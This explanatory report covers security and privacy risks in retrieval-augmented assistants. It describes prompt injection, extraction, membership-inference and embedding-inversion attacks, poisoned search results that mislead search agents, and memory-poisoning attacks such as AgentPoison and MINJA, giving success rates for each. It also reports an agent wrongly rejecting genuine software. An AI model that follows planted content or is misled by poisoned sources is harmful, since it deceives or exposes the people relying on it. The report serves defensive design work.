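David C, a technical director at the NCSC, thinks it may never be possible to remove prompt injection completely. In his view, marking text, training the model and detecting commands are all attempts to impose a distinction between commands and data that the technology doesn't have. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also admitted the problem may never be fully solved.

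The advantage of CaMeL and similar designs is that they don't need a model that can never be confused. Ordinary software decides which actions are allowed, and it doesn't follow commands planted in text. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that, alongside spotlighting and detectors, Microsoft has developed an approach called FIDES, which also tracks where data comes from.

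The two positions are closer than they seem. David C also recommends safeguards that don't rely on a language model, and cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on the subject. He advises companies to log what the model does and investigate failed actions, since attackers will probably need several attempts. His claim is about whether the model will follow a command, while CaMeL's guarantee covers what happens afterward. They disagree about how much useful work an assistant can do under such strict rules.

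Hines and colleagues describe a more fundamental solution, drawn from telephone networks. Early networks carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, and people learned to make free calls by imitating the signals. Phone companies ended this by moving the signals to a separate channel. A language model with a separate channel for instructions might be similarly safe, but the researchers see no straightforward way to build one with current designs.

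Until someone solves this problem, a company has to decide which failures it can accept. For a leave assistant that can't take actions or send data out, the worst case is a bad answer, which the employee can check with the personnel department. An assistant that approved leave and changed salaries based on what it read would need much stronger protection. David C advises that if the company can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be better not to use a language model for that job.

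## What private information can leak from the index?

An assistant that can't take actions or send data out can still reveal private information in its answers, with no planted command involved. Suppose the example company adds a salary file to the corpus so that the personnel department can ask about pay. The file's contents could leak in four ways:

| Route | What the other person needs | What they get |
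|---|---|---|
| Missing permission check | An ordinary question | A passage they may not read |
| Extraction | Many questions | Copies or paraphrases of stored text |
| Membership inference | The text of a document, and a few questions | A good guess at whether the index contains it |
| Embedding inversion | The stored embeddings, and usually access to the embedding model | Some or all of the original text |

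### Missing permission checks

An indexing program needs an account to read the company's files, and the easiest choice is one that can open everything. The program then copies the salary file into the index along with the leave policies. Most employees can't open the original salary file, but that restriction doesn't apply to the copy unless the program stored it with each passage. If it didn't, an employee can learn what the head of sales earns just by asking, without attacking the system. The retriever returns the salary passage because it matches the question, and the model answers from it.

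To prevent this, the company can store a list of permitted readers with each passage and check it against the person who asks. Checking before the search is safest, because the retriever then considers only passages this employee may read. Forbidden passages don't reach the prompt or take up places in the top-k. The main drawback is a slower search. A search that moves from neighbor to neighbor through a graph can also miss good passages if most of the neighbors are off limits.

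The program can instead search everything and remove forbidden passages before it assembles the prompt. This also keeps them from the model, but it can leave few or no passages for the prompt. Suppose an employee may read 20% of the passages, and the forbidden ones are as likely to rank highly as the permitted ones. The top ten results then contain two permitted passages on average, and about 11% of searches leave none (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107).

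Filtering the finished answer is much weaker than keeping the salary file from the model, because by then the model has already read it. A filter might catch "$180,000" but miss "about three times your own salary". Even a refusal can reveal private information, since "I can't discuss the layoff plan" confirms that the plan exists.

A permission check can also let private information through if the permissions are outdated or wrong. If the index updates its copy of the permissions once a week, someone who leaves the personnel department could still get answers about salaries for several days. A file shared with the whole company by mistake will pass the check too, and the assistant can show it to employees who wouldn't have known where to look for it.

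### Drawing out stored text

Some assistants search text that none of their users are allowed to read in full. A clinic might let its chatbot draw on past consultations for general advice, but not reveal them. Xu and colleagues call such material protected knowledge. In an extraction attack, someone who can only ask questions and read the answers collects this material piece by piece.

In an early test, reported in *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sent 250 questions to a system that searched 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and answered with GPT-3.5. In 116 cases, the response repeated at least 20 tokens of a stored email word for word. Another 250 questions, aimed at personal details, extracted 205 items such as phone numbers and email addresses. The leak was serious, but the system retrieved only 452 emails for the first set of questions, less than 0.1%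 of the collection.

The same study found that retrieval can protect private text that the model memorized in training. The researchers used GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model whose training data included the Enron emails. They gave it the openings of 1,000 training examples and counted how often it continued with something close to the original.

| Added to the prompt | Training texts reconstructed, out of 1,000 |
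|---|---|
| Nothing | 213 |
| Random characters | 211 |
| An instruction to protect private data | 203 |
| Retrieved Wikipedia passages | 70 |
| Retrieved medical dialogues | 34 |
| Retrieved emails from another organization | 33 |

Adding random characters to the prompt made almost no difference, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the drop. The model probably relied more on the retrieved text and less on its memory, which helps only if the retrieved text is harmless. In a related test with 5,000 prompts, the model on its own gave out 27 phone numbers from its training data. With the other organization's emails in the corpus, it gave out 17 from its training data and 65 from the retrieved emails.

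Newer attacks recover much more of a corpus. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) tested one on five systems with 1,000 documents each and language models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker knew nothing about the documents, the retriever or the model. The attack recovered 68.5–79.3% of the documents in three systems with 2,000 questions, and 92.1–96.9% in the other two with 1,000. It took between 208 and 997 questions to recover half of a corpus. A document counted as recovered if a long enough sequence of its words reappeared in order, so some copies were incomplete.

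These were tiny corpora. At the attack's best rate, 1.03 questions per new document, copying 100,000 passages would take 103,000 questions. With a limit of 100 questions a day, a single account would need almost three years. But the limit does little to protect a particular passage, such as one containing the head of sales's salary, because an attacker can ask about it directly.

Coşğun and colleagues tested screening the questions and answers with another model, Llama Guard 3. It blocked 1.2% to 40.8% of the attack's questions, depending on the system, and the attack still recovered 50.7% to 96.3% of the documents.

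*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared four defenses against six attacks. One defense, a model that rejected suspicious questions, stopped most attacks that openly asked for copies but failed against IKEA, an attack whose questions looked like ordinary requests for information.

The strongest defense in that comparison was to retrieve only passages with a minimum similarity to the question, because many extraction questions resemble nothing in the corpus. Raising the minimum to 0.5 or more brought extraction close to zero for nearly all the attacks, but the system also failed to retrieve many passages that honest users needed.

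Having the model summarize passages instead of quoting them reduced copying in every attack that Qi and colleagues tested. Zeng and colleagues had found that summaries cut untargeted extraction by about half but did little against questions aimed at particular details. With the Enron emails, summarizing slightly increased the number of personal details that leaked. A good summary keeps the facts most relevant to the question, which may be the ones the attacker wants.

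A paraphrase can also leak information that a check for copied text would miss. In Coşğun and colleagues' tests, a rival attack called RAGCrawler recovered at most 1% of the documents in close to their original wording. But in one system, the searches behind the attack's useful answers retrieved 63.9% of the documents. That figure overstates the leak, because an answer may not use every passage in the prompt, but a defense that only blocks long quotations would have missed most of the leak.

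### Finding out whether a document is there

In membership inference, the attacker already has a document and tries to find out whether the index contains it. The answer can reveal private information that the document doesn't. If a clinic's assistant uses only the records of patients with a certain disease, confirming that someone's record is in the index reveals their diagnosis. An employee who filed a complaint could test whether it had reached the investigators' files.

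Researchers usually measure these attacks by AUC, the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen document in the index than to one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used 30 natural-sounding questions per document and reported near-perfect results on several datasets. In *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026), Nguyen, Ma and colleagues needed only five questions and reached an AUC of up to 0.991 on scientific and medical texts, compared with 0.915 for the earlier attack.

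Such questions are hard to detect. GPT-4 flagged about 6% of them. A detector that checks whether a question is unusually similar to a single document caught more, but in the worst case it also flagged 88% of harmless questions. Such false alarms are likely because an honest question about parental leave should also closely resemble the parental leave policy.

An attack with a high AUC can still produce mostly false positives. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 documents, of which 10 are in the index, with an attack that detects 90% of those present and wrongly reports 5% of the others. It reports 9 correctly and about 50 wrongly, so only about 15% of its positive results are right. The attack is more dangerous when the attacker tests a single document that they already strongly suspect is in the index.

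Near copies could also make the test give a false result. The two leave policies share almost all their wording, so a test for the 2022 version might come back positive because the index contains the current one.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Some companies keep their documents on their own servers and send only the embeddings to an outside search service, because they assume nobody can read a list of numbers. Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* reports that the tools companies use to catch documents leaving their networks can't read embeddings. Many other systems store the text in the same database as the embeddings, where a thief can read it directly.

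Embedding inversion turns an embedding back into text. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020) showed that an attacker could recover many of a sentence's words, though not the sentence itself. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues described Vec2Text, which tries to reconstruct the text itself. A trained model guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the stolen one and corrects the guess, repeating this up to 50 times.

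The attacker therefore needs access to the same embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) found that every inversion method it reviewed required either this access or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings. Access is usually easy to get, because anyone can download a public model or pay to use a commercial one.

Length strongly affects the results. Word overlap in the next table is a score from 0 to 100 that ignores word order.

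| Embedding model | Average length of text | Recovered exactly | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 99 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 32 tokens | 60.9% | 96 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 81 tokens | 8.0% | 84 |

On 128-token news texts unlike those in its training data, Vec2Text's output had a word overlap of 51.5 with the originals. A 150-token passage from the leave policy would probably come back as a rough paraphrase. A single row of the salary file, with a name, a job title and a figure, is short enough to be at real risk of being recovered accurately. In Morris and colleagues' test on 32-token clinical notes, Vec2Text recovered 89% of full names, and some of its errors were tiny, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson".

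Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the Vec2Text experiments in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and confirmed the main results. They also found that longer texts were harder to recover, and that Vec2Text could reconstruct some passwords, even though passwords have little meaning for an embedding to capture.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a less exact method of recovering text from embeddings that doesn't require training an attack for each embedding model. Its accuracy depends less on text length, with reported word overlap scores of 48 to 53 for texts of 16 to 128 tokens.

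More recent commercial models are vulnerable too. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, used Vec2Text on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about a dozen words. These are the shares it recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters:

| Embedding model | Health-related requests | General requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
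| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% |

GTR-base scored 92% in the 2023 study and under 15% here, even though the texts here were shorter. The new study allowed only five rounds of correction, considered one guess at a time and used different training text. The low score may therefore reflect a weaker attack rather than safer embeddings.

### Do per-token vectors reveal more?

There is good reason to suspect that late-interaction indexes leak text. A long passage is hard to reconstruct from a single embedding, which has to represent all of its text, but a late-interaction index keeps a separate vector for every token. ColBERTv2 groups similar vectors into clusters, and a vector's cluster number alone may narrow down which word it represents. On the other hand, each vector is short, and compression removes some of its detail.

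No study seems to have settled what private information can leak from a text index. The closest evidence is for page images. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) shows that an attacker can reconstruct pages from the stored vectors of ColPali-style retrievers, without any other information about the pages. The attacks failed when the index stored fewer, merged vectors for each page, although a better attack might work. The experiments covered only one family of models and no compressed indexes. Until someone tests a text index, a company should guard its token vectors as carefully as its documents.

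### What the defenses cost

Changing the stored embeddings slightly can make inversion much harder. Morris and colleagues added random noise that lowered search quality by about 2% and cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. Seputis and colleagues got a similar benefit from storing each number less precisely, which also saves space.

*Transform Before You Query* (2025) converts embeddings into a form from which Vec2Text recovers the original text poorly. A score for matching word sequences fell from 77 to around 20, while recall@300 fell by only about 1%. But a RAG system that uses the top five passages could lose more recall, because a passage can drop out of the top five and still be among the first 300.

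These tests mostly used an attacker who had not prepared for the defense. An attacker who knows about the noise could train an inversion model on noisy embeddings. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes a defense that is even easier to defeat. It multiplies every embedding by a secret number, which an attacker can undo by scaling each embedding back to length 1.

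A company can also replace private documents with invented ones that preserve their useful content, as *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024) proposes. This suits the clinic, where an invented patient can illustrate the same treatment. It doesn't suit the personnel department, which needs the real salaries. Answers also become less accurate when the invented text omits or changes an important detail.

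Differential privacy limits how much any single document can affect what the system outputs. Let D and D′ be two corpora that differ in one document. A system M satisfies the definition with privacy parameter ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

$$P(M(D)\in S)\;\leq\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)$$

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If an attacker thinks a document has a 50% chance of being in the index, one answer with ε = 1 can raise that to at most 73%. The ε values add up over repeated questions, so five such answers could raise it to 99%.

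Differential privacy conflicts with the main purpose of RAG, which is to find the one document that has the answer. Suppose the assistant answers "20 weeks" with probability 0.95 when the current leave policy is in the index and 0.01 when it isn't. The ratio is 95, so ε has to be at least ln 95 ≈ 4.6, which gives very little privacy. With ε = 1, the assistant could give the right answer at most 2.7% of the time. Differential privacy works better for facts that many documents share, such as the usual treatment for a common illness.

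Practical versions add noise to the model's output and, as Nguyen and colleagues note, need careful tuning to avoid spoiling the answers. Their attack still had an AUC of around 0.90 against one language model with this kind of noise.

Encrypting the stored index protects it if someone steals a disk or a backup, and slows search only slightly. But an ordinary search program has to decrypt the embeddings to compare them, so an intruder who controls the running server can still get them. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute with numbers it can't decrypt. It can leave the rankings mostly unchanged, but it is far slower, especially for late interaction, which makes many comparisons per passage.

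Neither kind of encryption limits what the answers reveal, because the model has to read the salary passage in plain text to answer a question about it. The company could avoid most of these risks by leaving salaries out of the index and having the personnel department look them up in the payroll system.

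## What changes when the model runs its own searches?

In agentic retrieval, the model writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again, whereas in the fixed pipeline a program searches once and the model answers from the results. A model that uses tools in a loop like this is called an agent. The loop helps when the second query depends on what the first one found, but it costs more to run and exposes the model to more text that could mislead it.

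### A question that needs two searches

Suppose an employee moved from the company's head office to its Canadian office four months ago. Their baby is due in two months, and they ask how long their parental leave will be. The Canadian policy grants 26 weeks, but under a separate transfer policy, employees keep their old office's benefits for 12 months after a move. The baby is due six months after the move, so the head office's 20 weeks still apply.

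A single search for parental leave in Canada would probably return the Canadian and head-office policies but miss the transfer policy, which doesn't mention parental leave. The model would then answer "26 weeks" and cite a genuine, current policy. An agent could do better:

1. It searches for "parental leave Canada" and finds the 26 weeks, along with a note that transferred employees should check the transfer policy.
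2. It searches for "transfer policy benefits" and finds the 12-month rule.
3. It compares the dates and answers "20 weeks" from the head-office policy, which the first search also returned.

The agent could write the second query only after reading the first results. It still has to notice the note, and if it stops after the first step, it gives the same wrong answer as the fixed pipeline.

### From FLARE to trained search agents

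*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, an early version of the loop built on GPT-3.5. The model drafts its next sentence without new passages. If every token in the draft has a probability above a chosen threshold, the system keeps the sentence. Otherwise, the system searches using the draft as the query, and the model rewrites the sentence with the results.

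On questions that combine facts from two Wikipedia articles, such as "Why did the founder of Versus die?", GPT-3.5 gave the exact answer 28.2% of the time without a search, 39.4% with one search and 51.0% with FLARE. On yes-or-no questions that need common sense, its accuracy was 72.9% without a search, 68.6% with one search and 77.3% with FLARE. FLARE's accuracy on these questions dropped when it searched for more than half of the sentences it wrote.

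FLARE searches according to a fixed rule. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to search. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. During an attempt, the model writes a query between two markers, and the software pauses it, runs the search, pastes in three passages and lets it continue. An attempt earns a reward only if the final answer exactly matches the expected one, and the model gets no examples of how to search. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar method that also trains without examples of good reasoning.

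The table shows average exact-match accuracy on seven question sets, all with the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No search | 18.1% |
| One search | 30.4% |
| Two search loops without training | 20.6% and 23.9% |
| Training to reason, without search | 27.6% |
| Search-R1 | 43.1% |

The untrained search loops did worse than a single search, so a loop doesn't automatically help a small model. Some of Search-R1's lead comes from training on two of the seven question sets, but it also beat the single search on the other five.

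Basing the reward only on the final answer is a safety weakness, because it gives the model no direct reason to prefer a reliable source to an unreliable one that happens to be right.

Larger models can now run the search loop from instructions alone. *AgenticRAG* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BRIGHT, a set of questions that share little wording with the documents that help answer them. Recall@1 was 49.6% with repeated searches and 8.4% with one, but repeated searching used about 2.6 times as many tokens. On FinanceBench, which has questions about company filings, the system answered 92% correctly. It would have reached 94% with the right evidence supplied, so relying on search lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. Each question took 115,000 tokens on average, 7.8 times as many as with a single search.

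### Is the fixed pipeline still needed?

I think it's worth sending only the harder questions to an agent, mainly because most questions to a leave assistant need only one fact. If 90% of questions went to a single search and 10% to an agent that costs 7.8 times as much, the average cost would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.8 = 1.68 times that of a single search, compared with 7.8 times if every question went to the agent. The hard part is sorting the questions, because some difficult ones look easy. For example, an employee who has moved to Canada might ask "How long is my parental leave?" without mentioning the move.

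Another option is to skip the search and put whole documents into the context. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared this with RAG on 162 safety questions about three factory machines. Two small GPT-5.4 models averaged 73.1% correct with all three manuals in every prompt, and 65.4% when an embedding search chose the passages. Including all the manuals made the cost per question 26 times higher. Another language model graded the answers, and larger models might show a different gap.

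Whole documents also have to fit in the model's context window. A company with 100,000 passages of 150 tokens each has 15 million tokens of text, about 14 times the 1.05 million that GPT-5.5 accepts. Putting everything in the prompt makes poisoning easier in one respect, because a planted passage no longer has to rank highly to reach the model.

### Agents that search files for words

An agent can also search without embeddings by using grep, a program that lists every line containing a given string. Unlike embeddings, grep can't match "baby" with "parental", but an agent that finds nothing can try another word, which a fixed pipeline can't do.

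Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 grep and similar commands on BrowseComp-Plus. The model answered 80.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 69.0% when it used an embedding retriever, and the whole test cost $1,016 instead of $1,440. It improved mainly by making better use of the relevant documents it found, rather than by finding more of them. It searched inside them for exact words and read the surrounding lines. This kind of search also needs no index, so an edited policy is searchable as soon as someone saves it.

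Older results were less favorable. *Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2026) used the much weaker Claude 3 Sonnet. On five sets of documents, its keyword agent averaged 91% of ordinary RAG's score for correct answers, but only 80% on a collection of essays. The agent did better than RAG on FinanceBench, with roughly 30–33% of answers correct compared with 24%.

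The software around the model can matter as much as the search method. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 116 questions about long chat histories. Grep beat embeddings in all ten when the results went straight into the context, but embeddings won in five when the software saved the results to a file that the model had to open. This change alone cut the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, using grep, from 93.1% to 55.2%.

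These figures are shaky. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 76.7% with grep in one experiment and 94.0% in a second with apparently the same settings, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The researchers' own agent software starts each question with 15 results from an embedding search, apparently even in the grep tests. The researchers don't claim that grep is better in general, and they note that the answers to questions about chat histories are often in the exact words someone used.

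The choice of search method may matter less with a strong model. In *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions from the same benchmark and scored 95.2% with both kinds of search, 94.0% with embeddings alone and 93.6% with grep alone.

Scale is a clearer limit, because grep searches the files again for each query. *GrepSeek* (2026) made this kind of search practical on 21 million documents only with special techniques, one of which cut search time up to 77-fold. The next table shows when I think each approach is best.

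| Situation | Approach |
|---|---|
| One passage has the whole answer | A single search |
| A few long documents, and mistakes are costly | Whole documents in the context |
| The answer depends on several documents | Repeated searches |
| Files change often, or questions contain exact names and codes | Repeated searches with grep |
| Millions of documents | An index, with or without a loop |

### How errors spread through the loop

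An agent can check a suspicious claim with another search, while a fixed pipeline has to work with the passages it already retrieved. For example, if a wiki page says parental leave is 30 weeks, the agent can look up the policy itself and find that it grants 20.

But every search brings in more text from outside authors. Suppose each passage has a 1% chance of being planted, independently of the others. The chance of receiving at least one planted passage is about 3% with three passages (1 − 0.99³) and about 14% with five searches of three passages each (1 − 0.99¹⁵).

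A false passage can also change what the agent searches for next. Suppose the first search for the transferred employee returns a wiki page with the false claim that transferred staff move to local terms on their first day. The agent now has no reason to look for the transfer policy, which would correct the mistake. It may instead search for details of the Canadian terms, find several genuine passages about them, and cite those passages in a wrong answer of "26 weeks".

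Jiang and colleagues noticed a similar problem in FLARE when the error came from the model itself. If the model's draft names the wrong university for Joe Biden, searching with that sentence may return misleading text about that university. They reduced the problem by removing low-probability words from the query, which raised accuracy from 48.8% to 51.0%. This wouldn't help if the model took the error from a false passage, because it would then assign the false words a high probability.

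Zhang and colleagues found that poisoning attacks succeeded much less often in systems that decide whether to search, since a planted passage can't influence an answer written without a search. However, attacks designed for simple RAG also worked on agents that use retrieval, with little or no modification.

### Search agents and hostile pages

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models as web-search agents on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one or three of the top search results with invented pages that promoted a particular product or service. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's answer recommended that product or service.

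The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded for some of the models. The last column also includes two kinds of attack that rarely worked.

| Model | Hidden command | One fake authority | Three sources that agree | Three sources that cite each other | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
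| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3 | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 | 31.4 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.3 | 14.2 | 24.8 | 37.2 | 13.4 |

False evidence often misled the agent, while commands hidden in a page almost never worked. The most effective attacks exploited the agent's cross-checking of sources, which is supposed to be its advantage. Attacks succeeded more often when more sources made the false claim, but repeating the same source had no effect. Agreement is good evidence only if the sources are independent, and one attacker can easily write an official-looking report, a news article and a forum post.

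These rates apply only when the attacker's pages have already reached the top of the results, so they overstate the risk for an ordinary question. They also leave out some of the attacker's influence. When three sources cited each other, 15% of the answers that didn't recommend the product still moved noticeably toward the attacker's claim.

In a smaller test on software for agents, the safest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrongly rejected a genuine program, OpenClaw, in 8 of 10 cases where there was no attack. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases.

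Warnings in the prompt helped only partly. Chen and colleagues told models to examine their sources and compare claims, which lowered the attack success rate but didn't bring it to zero. *SafeSearch* (2025) tested search agents on 300 cases covering five kinds of risk, including misinformation and planted commands. It found the agents highly vulnerable to unreliable results, and reminders to be careful gave limited protection.

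Newer models can resist some kinds of attack but remain vulnerable to others. *ANGLER* (2026) tested agents that operate websites. Across four kinds of attack, GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with hostile content on a page at most 5.4% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at most 2.3%. A fifth kind, which the paper calls direct prompt injection, succeeded 32.5% of the time against GPT-6.1 Sol and 32.9% against Claude Sonnet 5.5.

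*ANGLER* also has some evidence that agents can recover after engaging with an attack. Across the models tested, agents engaged with fake pop-ups 52.4% of the time, but the attacker reached the final goal in only 17.1% of cases. In many cases, the agent may have engaged at first and then abandoned the attacker's path partway through.

### Memory that the agent writes

Many agents save notes about earlier conversations and tasks, then search them when a new request arrives. This memory is another corpus, but the agent writes much of it. Xu and colleagues therefore treat memory as one of the places where poisoning can occur.

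Suppose the leave assistant reads the false wiki page about transfers and saves a note that transferred staff get local terms on their first day. The personnel department corrects the page the next morning, but the note remains. It may look like the assistant's own knowledge instead of a claim from a page any employee could edit. If employees share the assistant's memory, the note can mislead someone else months later.

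Researchers have studied several ways to plant such records, which differ in what the attacker needs:

- **AgentPoison** plants records in an agent's memory or document collection, so that they turn up when a request contains a chosen phrase. The attacker needs to know the retriever and, in Zhang and colleagues' classification, the contents of the collection.
- **MINJA** needs much less. The attacker is an ordinary user who talks to the agent and gets it to save the harmful records itself.
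- **MemoryGraft** also plants records in memory, and Xu and colleagues list it with the other two as an attack that can affect an agent's later plans and actions.

The 99% refusal rate that Zhang and colleagues measured on Natural Questions also came from AgentPoison. The rate fell to 5% when the corpus had more correct passages. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the planted texts filled the search results but caused no refusals. AgentPoison can therefore control a search without controlling the answer, but these results are weak evidence about agents that take actions.

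It is unclear how often attackers have used memory poisoning outside research. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says it is mainly something security researchers demonstrate and that attackers don't yet use it widely. That is one expert's judgment, not a count of incidents. Attacks may also be hard to trace, because a poisoned note can sit unused for months and the page it came from may be gone by the time it causes a wrong answer.

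Kasabji recommends storing the source and date of every memory and letting unverified ones expire. The company could then delete the note about transfers when the wiki page it came from changes. He also points out that testing an assistant in a single session shows very little about how it will behave after weeks of accumulated memory.
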